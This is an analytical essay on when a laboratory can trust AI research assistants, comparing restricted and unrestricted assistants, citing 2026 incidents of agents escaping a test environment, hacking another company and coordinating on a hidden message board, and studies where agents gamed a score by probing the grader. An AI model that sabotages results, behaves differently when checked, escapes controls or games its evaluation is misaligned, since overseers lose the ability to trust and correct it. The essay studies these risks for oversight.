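A laboratory that is short of reviewer hours could use some results after a quick look or no check at all. In the worked example, using an unchecked result is worthwhile only if the assistant is right more than five times in six. This threshold is based on the assumption that errors are accidental and as likely to affect a trivial result as an important one. To trust the assistant, the laboratory must also believe that it does not choose its errors to harm the people who rely on its results.

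### Errors aimed at the reader

Suppose two assistants are each right 70% of the time. All of the first assistant's mistakes come from ignorance or haste. The second makes mostly the same mistakes, but a few of its errors are deliberate, meant to help a certain model pass its safety review. A laboratory that only counts correct outputs can't tell the two apart.

The second assistant could do a lot of harm with the lie-detecting probe. It might leave the data set without examples of the kind of lie the model under review tells, and then describe the data set accurately. The code would run and reproduce the reported accuracy. Reviewers who had learned to check for leaked test examples and missing length controls would find nothing wrong.

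Deliberate errors are therefore both harder to detect and more damaging. Suppose reviewers catch only 20% of deliberate errors, and each one they miss does 50 units of damage instead of 5. The unrestricted assistant's checked output then loses all its value, on average, once about one output in a hundred contains a deliberate error. Even a 10% chance that the assistant sabotages a tenth of its outputs lowers the expected value just as much.

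Passing 352 checks in a row is strong evidence that an assistant is reliable if it makes mistakes at a steady rate. It is weak evidence if the assistant can tell when somebody is checking, or if it waits for a result that matters before introducing an error. Checking a random sample of outputs helps, provided that reviewers would recognize a deliberate error.

An assistant that only returns text can still write a misleading answer, but it can't alter the record of an experiment or coordinate with other copies of itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that agents at OpenAI had coordinated for months by leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about.

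### The trust discount

The trust discount is how much less a result changes readers' beliefs because they doubt its producer. A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues expects it to be enormous. The main risk the paper describes is that people will believe misleading AI research. The commenter thinks people will instead notice that some of it is slop, without knowing which parts, and so update less on all of it. Millions of AI papers that look as good as human ones might then change beliefs only as much as thousands of human papers would.

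A simple model shows how much doubt would produce such a discount. Suppose a sound paper supports a hypothesis 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false, while a worthless paper supports it half the time either way. A reader who starts at 50% moves to 90% after a supportive paper that is certainly sound, but only to 78% if the paper has a 70% chance of being sound. On average, that doubt removes about 60% of the evidence the paper would otherwise provide. For a thousand papers to provide no more evidence than one paper known to be sound, the reader would have to think that only about 4% of them were sound.

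Shared errors can produce a large discount more easily. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the assistant's work points to the truth, and a 30% chance that a single flaw runs through all of it and makes its conclusion no better than a coin toss. A reader who starts at 50% cannot get past 85%, however many papers the assistant writes. Two supportive papers from unrelated authors, each with a 70% chance of being sound, would take the same reader to 93%. The commenter's figure is a guess, but it is more plausible if readers suspect a common flaw than if they suspect each paper separately.

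The calculation of net research value already subtracts the harm from errors that reviewers miss, so discounting every result for those errors would count them twice. A further discount makes sense only for doubts that the calculation leaves out, such as those about shared errors and sabotage. If such doubts halve the influence of the unrestricted assistant's results, they halve both the good and the harm from those results, and the assistant's total in the worked example falls from 4.0 to 2.0 a week.

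Restriction gives readers less reason to fear sabotage, but the commenter was mainly concerned with slop, which a chatbot can also produce. Better presentation might lead readers to discount any assistant's output less. Another participant in the discussion has been building an interface that would give each result a one-click replication script and list the data sets and assumptions it shares with other results, but hasn't yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

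### The opportunity cost of distrust

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers*, by its researcher Sam Bowman, is about the first AI systems able to do research at roughly the level of human experts. If those systems have a motive to sabotage research or hide their abilities, Bowman writes, developers will at best face "enormous opportunity costs from our inability to trust our best tools", and at worst will trust the tools anyway and fail to notice the sabotage.

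A laboratory that restricts its assistants gives up some of its best tools and some of the research they could have done. This argument therefore favours restriction only if the alternative is a powerful agent whose results nobody dares to use, or one that people trust when they shouldn't.

Bowman would rather find out whether the powerful systems deserve trust. He proposes about half a dozen largely independent checks, including examining a model's internals, trying to provoke misbehaviour and monitoring the model in use. When a check reveals a warning sign, the developer undoes part of the training and tries again. He acknowledges that every retry favours models that can get past the checks. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that a developer with only two or three could fail after even a handful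 of repeats.

When Bowman wrote the essay, he saw essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly couldn't have caught. But Anthropic later assessed incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests, and reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Better audits might have, so this doesn't refute Bowman, but passing the earlier audits wasn't enough to show that a model could be trusted. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

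### Work that stopped in 2026

Distrust can also stop work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI temporarily shut down runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) on the latest models the company planned to release. Smaller training runs and other research continued. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its later account.

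Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests of them, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August most of that training had resumed, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review or a better monitoring classifier. Since April, Anthropic had also been moving staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security work. Gizmodo quotes Anthropic as saying that this effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary.

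OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and also covered internal use of frontier models.

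In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Both failings would make its output harder to rely on without a full check. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

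None of these accounts measures how much research the companies lost. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work but didn't count the results it lost. It moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, so alignment research may have lost less than other work. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra concerned a product release and doesn't show how much OpenAI's own researchers would have gained from the model.

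The lost weeks probably matter less than they appear to. If OpenAI's agents had done nothing during the two-week and 11-day pauses, they would have lost about 7% of a year. In the worked example, reviewers leave 30 of the unrestricted assistant's outputs unchecked every week. If the laboratory kept these outputs instead of discarding them, one week's backlog would give reviewers three weeks of work while the assistant was idle.

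This works only if the laboratory still trusts the backlog. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. A laboratory that discovers misbehaviour may likewise have to recheck results it has already accepted. Rechecking takes reviewer hours, which are scarcer than agent hours, and could easily be a greater loss than the pause.

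An assistant without tools would have avoided some of this disruption. The terms of OpenAI's first shutdown in July did not cover text-only use. The monitoring OpenAI later required for its stronger models applied mainly to work involving tools, and it increased the monitored work's computing use by about 20%. But extra computing is a minor expense for a laboratory limited by reviewers' time.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

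Taking away an assistant's tools limits its ability to pursue a hidden goal but doesn't remove the goal. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, proposed training a system that never acquires a hidden goal. His "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no preference about what people do with the estimates. In July 2026, LawZero set out a detailed case for trusting it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, blame hidden goals on two parts of current training. Developers train models to imitate people, who have goals, and then reward the models for answers that have the desired effect on evaluators.

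The design changes both parts. Before training, a program would rewrite each source as a true statement. A blog post claiming that a lie-detecting probe works would become a record that its author made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements would go into the data as facts.

The predictor then has to explain the records. For the blog post, the possible explanations must always include that the probe works. A companion model called the Explainer can generate others, such as that the author tested the probe on unusually easy lies. The predictor assigns probabilities to these explanations, and training pushes it towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of starting beliefs on the data. A user could therefore ask whether the probe works, rather than what an expert would say about it.

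Training must never use the consequences of the predictor's answers, a rule Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Developers may not reward a prediction because somebody acted on it and things went well, or choose between versions of the predictor on that basis. Once the predictor is in use, ordinary code that people can audit checks each answer before release. The code gets the predictor's estimate of how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of harm compared with withholding it, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

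If this worked, the assistant would attach a trustworthy probability to each answer, and a laboratory short of reviewers could rely on answers whose probability was above its trust threshold and check only the others. The laboratory's spot checks would also be informative again, because the predictor would have no reason to behave differently when nobody was checking.

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

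probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is defined by sorting all possible predictors into bands by their distance from the training target. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, since the paper doesn't measure R or C.

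The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the case depends on the arguments that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider require a predictor to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, and few predictors would do that by chance. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal about consequences, and so does not directly favour the dangerous predictors.

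Both arguments are plausible, but the claim about R also has to hold among accurate predictors, since training is supposed to produce one. A system that predicts people well must contain a good model of how people deceive, and it might develop an internal optimizer with its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting deception is different from practising it, and that an internal optimizer would either have to show up in the explanations or keep producing coordinated wrong answers, which training penalizes. They concede that some of the predictor's beliefs might be impossible to express in words, and so might never appear in an explanation.

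The theorem also isn't a general guarantee of safety. It measures danger by the probabilities that follow from the training data, which could miss a hazard. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

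The system in the July paper is unfinished. For example, the paper gives requirements for the program that rewrites sources, on which the whole design depends, but no completed algorithm. No comparable argument supports the agents already used in laboratories. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" for its own training runs.

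### How agency could return

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique of the 2025 proposal, objects that even a pure predictor could give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, the predictor might list steps that include building an agent to do the job. A person who followed those steps would build the kind of agent the design was meant to avoid.

A program could do the same without a person by generating a thousand plans, using the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carrying out the best. The predictor would still have no preferences, but the program and the predictor together would act as an agent, choosing actions to bring about an outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this. They want any such program to be open to audit and subject to the guardrail, but their theorem doesn't cover the safety of the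 combined system.

A search of this kind can also make accidental errors work much like deliberate ones, because it can find the harmful plans that the predictor misjudges. Suppose the predictor misses the danger in one of every 1,000 harmful plans. If a program submits 1,000 harmful plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets past the guardrail. A laboratory that wants to benefit from errors being accidental therefore has to restrict both how it trains the predictor and how people and programs use it.

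The critique's other main objection is that a system that can't act will be bad at science. Scientists learn about causes by intervening, since observational data often fit several causal explanations. For example, if lie-detecting probes work better on larger models, the reason could be size or something about how developers train large models. The obvious way to find out is to vary one and hold the other fixed. The critique concludes that laboratories whose AI can explore will stay ahead.

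A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to get because causes generally come before effects and people usually use causal language correctly. The author answered that a system relying on these would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist. That answer seems too strong, because Bengio and colleagues include the results of experiments in the training data and restrict the predictor's causal models to ones that respect the order of events. The predictor could therefore learn from interventions that other people made, although somebody would still have to run each new experiment.

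### Trust for one kind of task

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when a person should let an AI agent make decisions. The conditions for delegating whatever decision comes up differ greatly from those for delegating only one type of decision.

Universal delegation requires "total trust", even if the person and the agent want the same things. Whenever the person learns that the agent expects an option to have at least a certain value, she must come to expect at least that value herself. If the agent's goals may differ from hers, the condition is harder to meet, because after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would have to rank the options as it does. Handing alignment research over to AI entirely would come close to requiring this kind of trust.

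A single type of decision requires much less, as a bet on the weather shows. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her adviser will forecast either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. She believes the adviser is far too cautious, and that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one.

She should let the adviser decide. At a price of 0.5, she gains nothing on average by choosing for herself, but the adviser will buy only when rain is coming, for an average gain of 0.25. At prices where the adviser would make the same choice whatever its forecast, she loses nothing by delegating. Yet she doesn't totally trust the adviser. If the price were 0.9 and the forecast were 60%, the adviser would refuse a ticket that she was certain would win. Across a wider range of decisions, disagreements like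 this could make delegation a mistake.

A laboratory can judge an assistant the same way. It might accept an assistant's verdict on whether a training run has failed, because it knows how often those verdicts have been right and how much harm a wrong one would do. It could do this without trusting the assistant to judge whether a new model is scheming. Herrmann and colleagues assume both sides maximize expected utility, which they admit rarely holds in practice, so their conditions are a benchmark rather than a test a laboratory could apply directly.

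This argument also applies to an unrestricted agent, which the laboratory could trust with training runs and nothing else. But an agent with tools might not stay within that task. The models that hacked Hugging Face, for example, started out in a controlled test. A restriction that the assistant can't get around keeps its range of decisions narrow, so evidence from past tasks remains relevant.

Herrmann and colleagues also give a reason to prefer the unrestricted agent. They use "reach" for the range of decisions an agent can get access to, and show that it can be rational to choose a somewhat misaligned agent over a perfectly aligned one with less reach. But greater reach can also lead to worse situations than the person would have faced alone. The result therefore supports narrow trust more clearly than it supports restricted assistants.

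Users can be completely confident in an assistant's motives and still not know whether its answers are right. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if its answers don't depend on the effects those answers would have, and they note that an honest predictor can still be mistaken. If every study in its training data assumed that models behave the same way in tests as in normal use, the predictor could repeat that assumption and still be honest in this sense.

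## How AI help with checking changes the comparison

In the worked example, people do all the checking and never get faster. But laboratories are already handing much of this work to AI. If AI makes checking fast enough, the unrestricted assistant's backlog becomes usable research, and the restricted assistant may lose its advantage.

### The race between writing and checking

Kuhle works out when faster checking can keep up with faster writing. In his model, halving the cost of writing a paper, c_w, doubles the number of papers, other things being equal. Halving the checking time κ doubles the number that readers can check. If both halve, readers check the same share as before. What gets checked therefore depends only on the ratio

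A × c_w / κ.

When reviewer hours (A) are scarce and fixed, readers check a wider range of authors only if checking time falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. In one of Kuhle's examples, readers start with too little time to check every paper, and checking time falls proportionally twice as fast as writing costs. By the time writing costs have halved, checking time has fallen to a quarter of its original level and readers can check every paper. If checking time doesn't fall at all, the range of authors they check shrinks towards nothing as writing costs fall.

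Agents' working time per researcher at OpenAI rose elevenfold between May and October 2026. If their output grew at the same rate, the time needed to check each piece of work would have had to fall by more than 90% in those five months for the same reviewers to check a larger share. Published research is growing more slowly. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counts 26.8% more submissions to the preprint server arXiv in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, so checking time would only have had to fall by about 21% to keep pace.

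A laboratory can gain from faster checking even if the assistant's output grows more than checking speeds up. Suppose the unrestricted assistant's output quadruples to 160 outputs a week while checking time halves to 2 hours per output. Reviewers then check 20 outputs a week instead of 10, and net research value doubles to 8.0, although the share they check falls from a quarter to an eighth. The smaller share does harm only if people start using unchecked outputs.

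### How fast checking would have to become

Each checked output from the unrestricted assistant is worth 0.4, so reviewers would have to check about 23.4 of them a week to match the restricted assistant's 9.4. With 40 hours available, they could spend about 1.7 hours on each. If tools cut the checking time from 4 hours to below 1.7 and the detection rate stays at 0.8, the unrestricted assistant is worth more per week.

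The same tools would presumably speed up checks of the restricted assistant's work too, but this makes no difference to its total:

| Checking time per output | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours unrestricted, 2 hours restricted | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 2 hours unrestricted, 1 hour restricted | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 1 hour unrestricted, 30 minutes restricted | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| 30 minutes unrestricted, 15 minutes restricted | 16.0 | 9.4 |

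Faster checking helps an assistant that has a backlog of unchecked outputs, but the restricted assistant has none because its reviewers already check all 15 of its outputs. They could use the time saved to check more deeply, but even perfect detection would raise the total only to 10.5. To reach 16.0, the restricted assistant would have to produce about 26 outputs a week. Running a second copy might achieve that, if somebody had time to find and set up enough questions it could answer.

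Better detection can't close the gap without faster checking. Even if reviewers caught every error in the ten unrestricted outputs they have time to check, the total would be 7.0. Faster checking, however, can make up for a somewhat lower detection rate. If each check took an hour, the unrestricted assistant would stay ahead as long as reviewers caught at least 69% of its wrong outputs.

### How many errors AI reviewers catch

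The AI conference AAAI ran the largest trial of AI review in late 2025. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system, which reviewed all 22,977 papers in the conference's main review phase in less than a day, for under a dollar each. They also tested it on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference, and it caught 64% of them. It did best on errors of correctness, catching 76%, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 45%.

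Other tests found similar results for the best systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and the strongest AI reviewers caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71% and the worst caught 30%. The best systems caught a much larger share of errors than human reviewers did in earlier trials, although the papers and errors were different. At AAAI, an AI wrote the planted errors and another judged whether the reviews had found them, so the test may have favoured errors that AI notices easily.

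King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI and human reviews of the same 124 papers. The human reviewers were well-paid experts, and most authors rated their reviews highly. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged both sets. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better in every pair, and that three former journal editors who read ten pairs preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington also found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

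In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave calls the paper provocative but says it doesn't substantiate its headline. A higher detection rate also doesn't necessarily make a review better. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after revision, and they cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

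AI reviewers seem to be better at checking details than at understanding what a paper is for. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with noticing that numbers had been reported in the wrong order, producing a physiologically impossible value. Another pointed out that a reviewer had missed the purpose of a method, which may have been to come close to the existing accuracy with less computation. For alignment research, misunderstanding a paper's purpose is more worrying than missing a detail, because the hardest part is often deciding what a result implies.

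AI also reviews a lot of code, including most pull requests at the software company that doubled its output. The revert rate there stayed steady, but that doesn't show how many errors the AI catches. For formal proofs, the computer's check is almost certain to be correct if the formal statement is right.

### Using AI reviews to screen output

An AI reviewer could help a laboratory even if human checks took as long as before. Suppose, for illustration, that it rejects 64% of wrong outputs, never rejects a correct one and takes up no human reviewers' time. About 32 of the unrestricted assistant's 40 outputs would remain, and 87% of those would be correct. That is above the trust threshold of five in six, so the laboratory could use even the outputs that nobody had time to check. If people check ten of the remaining outputs and catch 80% of the errors in them, the week's total is about 11.7.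 The same AI reviewer raises the restricted assistant's total only to about 10.1.

This lead is fragile. If the AI reviewer also rejected a fifth of the correct outputs, the unrestricted total would fall to about 7.3. If each AI review took a person half an hour to read, the reading would use 20 of the 40 reviewer hours, and the total would be about 9.1. The calculation also assumes that human reviewers are no worse at catching the errors that AI has missed, which is optimistic.

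A single-prompt reviewer might not catch enough errors to serve as a screen. In the worked example, a screen has to catch more than 53% of wrong outputs before the outputs it passes are worth using unchecked. When Biswas and colleagues simply asked a model to review each paper, it caught 43% of the planted errors.

### Whether reviewers save time

AI reviews cost little to produce, but Kuhle's κ is the time people spend. AAAI added the AI reviews to the human ones and did not replace any reviewers. In a voluntary survey, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 14% of the reviewers and conference officials said an AI review had changed their assessment of a paper. Some respondents complained that the reviews were too long and focused on minor issues, both of which make them take more time to read.

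A randomized experiment at another conference suggests that limited AI help changes little. At ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models or one that allowed limited use. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, while reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. But 22.5% of the survey respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway, which would make any real effect look smaller.

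AI feedback can change what reviewers write. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a study at the ICLR conference in which 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them. These updates may raise the detection rate, but they also take time.

A trial at NeurIPS in 2026 should give better evidence about the quality of assisted reviews. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns participating reviewers to work without help, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that comes with more structured guidance. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing which kind each one is. The conference has described only the design so far. Its plan lists the effects on reviews and how reviewers used the model, but not the hours they spent, which the worked example needs.

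A laboratory could also use the AI reviewer to check its assistants' drafts before people see them. ICML offered authors this kind of feedback from a Google tool before the submission deadline, and about 4,500 papers received it, each within roughly half an hour. Fixing errors at that stage would raise reliability (ρ) without using reviewer hours.

### Models that check their own work

The simplest form of AI checking is to have the assistant reread its own output. In Ahuja's study of financial documents, this took 2.3 times as long as a plain answer. Ahuja concludes that self-checking was the only setup to exceed the error limit. But by the paper's counts, answers with only citations and stated confidence exceeded it almost as often.

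Self-checking didn't make the answers more accurate either. Compared with plain answers, accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 cases where it changed, though this could be chance. On the task of reconciling a balance with a transaction log, accuracy was 83% for plain answers and 76% after self-checking. Self-checking did improve citations, raising the share of quoted passages that appeared in the source from 93.3% to 95.2%. That makes sense, because looking for a quotation in a document is a new test, while redoing a calculation may repeat the mistake.

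These were routine financial tasks, so the exact figures don't carry over to research. But given these results, a laboratory has little reason to count a model's approval of its own work as a separate check.

### When papers and reviewers share errors

Readers could also avoid the backlog by asking an AI to summarize all the research on a question. Kuhle shows how this can fail. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer. Some papers are independent, and each of these is right with probability q. The rest all copy one AI's answer. The summary reports the majority answer.

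If the AI is wrong, only independent papers can be right. When copies make up a share s of the literature, the correct papers make up (1 − s)q of it. They are in the majority only if

s < 1 − 1/(2q).

At q = 0.8, the limit is 0.375. If 300 of 1,000 papers were copies, about 560 papers would still be right when the AI was wrong, so the summary would be correct. With 400 copies, only about 480 would be right, and the summary would repeat the AI's error. The limit is always below a half, so the summary can be wrong even when most papers are independent.

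The summary can fail even if AI-written papers copy the AI's answer only some of the time. If they copy it half the time and otherwise reach independent answers of the same quality, their share could rise to 75% before the summary failed.

AI reviewers can lower the limit. Suppose the reviewer accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but accepts a dissenting paper only with probability r. The limit becomes 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)). At q = 0.8, a reviewer that accepts half of dissenting papers lowers it from 37.5% to about 17%. If the reviewer accepts fewer than a quarter of them, the summary repeats the AI's answer even when no paper was written with AI. Kuhle suggests letting summaries draw on papers that haven't been through review. This would avoid the reviewer's filtering, but the summaries would still include papers that copy the AI's answer.

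Unlike readers of the wider literature, a laboratory knows which model produced each result and can give less weight to results from the same model. But the discount may have to be large. If 80% of the papers came from one AI and q were 0.8, each AI paper would have to count for less than 0.15 of an independent one. Using models from several companies may not restore independence. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across providers.

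Restricted assistants can share errors in the same way, and Kuhle's model is deliberately simple. Still, in the worked example, the risk is greater for the unrestricted assistant, which overtakes the restricted one only if the laboratory relies on AI to speed up or replace human checks. People can check all the restricted assistant's output themselves.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

AI might help people check work on fuzzy tasks by dividing a hard judgement into easier questions. In one method, called debate, two AI systems argue over a claim until the dispute narrows to a single point, which a person then judges. This could greatly reduce checking time, because nobody would have to read the whole argument.

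Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods of this kind would work for a safety assessment. Some of the smaller questions would still be fuzzy. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model reveals about whether the next model is scheming. Existing methods assume one person can answer each question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about this one. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider whether this is true an open question for alignment research.

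The answers also have to be combined. Debate breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, so it is clear how they combine. But in a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another. Suppose a scheming model has a 10% chance of passing each of four tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing them all. But if all four rest on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and the model would pass every test if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. Checking each test separately wouldn't reveal the difference.

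Using less evidence would make combining it easier, but if an agent chooses the most important papers, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest instead that an agent write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, to test whether they left out anything important. This could save reviewers many hours, but if the original research shared an error, new papers that summarized it accurately would repeat the error.

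### Restricted models as reviewers

A laboratory could also let an unrestricted agent do the research and use restricted models to check it. Giving a reviewer a narrow job seems to help. In the AAAI system, separate stages looked for different kinds of error. On average, the stage assigned to a given kind of error caught 61% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for a single general prompt. The full process caught 64%, so the separate stages alone achieved most of the improvement. Some stages also had tools such as a Python interpreter, which may explain part of the gain.

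Narrow models have done much worse. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested two publicly downloadable models tuned for machine-learning papers. In their own field, they caught 1.7% and 2.8% of the planted errors and missed nearly all the blatant ones. This is compatible with the AAAI result because the stages there ran on a frontier model. A capable model can benefit from a narrow job, but a model tuned for one field may not be capable enough to do the job at all. Two models are too few to judge all narrow reviewers, and their size or tuning may matter more than their subject.

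A weaker reviewer can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the first reviewer catches 70% of errors. A second reviewer that is just as good but tends to miss the same errors might catch only a fifth of what the first missed, bringing the total to 76%. An independent reviewer that catches just 30% of errors would bring it to 79%. But even complete independence can't make up for very low skill. An independent reviewer that catches 2.8% of errors would leave the total below 71%.

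Litvak's results suggest that combining different reviewers catches more errors. Together, the systems he tested caught 93 of the 100 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. Refine.ink, a commercial review tool, caught the most errors that no other system found, but it was expensive per error found. Combining reviews probably also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count and which people would have to sort through.

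Using an independent reviewer may justify a larger loss of skill when errors are deliberate than when they are accidental. A scheming agent could choose not to report sabotage by another copy of itself, even if it is very good at finding mistakes. A restricted reviewer that isn't scheming would at least report the errors it noticed, though it might miss well-hidden ones.

A reviewer without tools can't find, on its own, errors that show up only when experiments are rerun. It can still comment on the manuscript, as the AI did in one version of King and Worthington's test, where it had only the manuscript and the reviewing instructions. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a 12-week experiment in which AI agents produced 936 studies and set up a journal to review some of them.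 The agents that reviewed for the journal reran experiments on the original data and found errors that nobody could have seen by reading the manuscript. A reviewer without tools would need a person or another program to do those reruns, and would have to trust the results.

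## When restriction removes the most valuable contributions

In most of the comparisons so far, a correct output had the same value whichever assistant produced it. That assumption is wrong if restriction rules out the most valuable results. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 are relevant here because the agents in them worked on real alignment problems with much more freedom than a restricted assistant would have.

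### Agents on a problem with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described nine agents working on an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise models that are smarter than they are. In the experiment, a weak model plays the part of the people. It labels examples, and the agents have to train a stronger model without seeing the correct labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

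PGR = (trained model − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best PGR was 0.23, on a task of judging which chat replies people prefer. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, could each run their own experiments, and they shared findings and code. They reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

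That comparison favors the agents, because the two people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Results on other data are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

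The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale. The researchers suspect that they didn't get good enough signals from the production model. They also think the agents' ideas tend to depend on features specific to the models and data they were developed on.

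The agents gamed the score in several ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the weak teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked instead of learning from the teacher's labels. Others extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

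### Ten alignment failures

The second study, from August, is closer to everyday work on model safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score.

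The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed, and then took the geometric mean, which is low if a method does badly on even one benchmark. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

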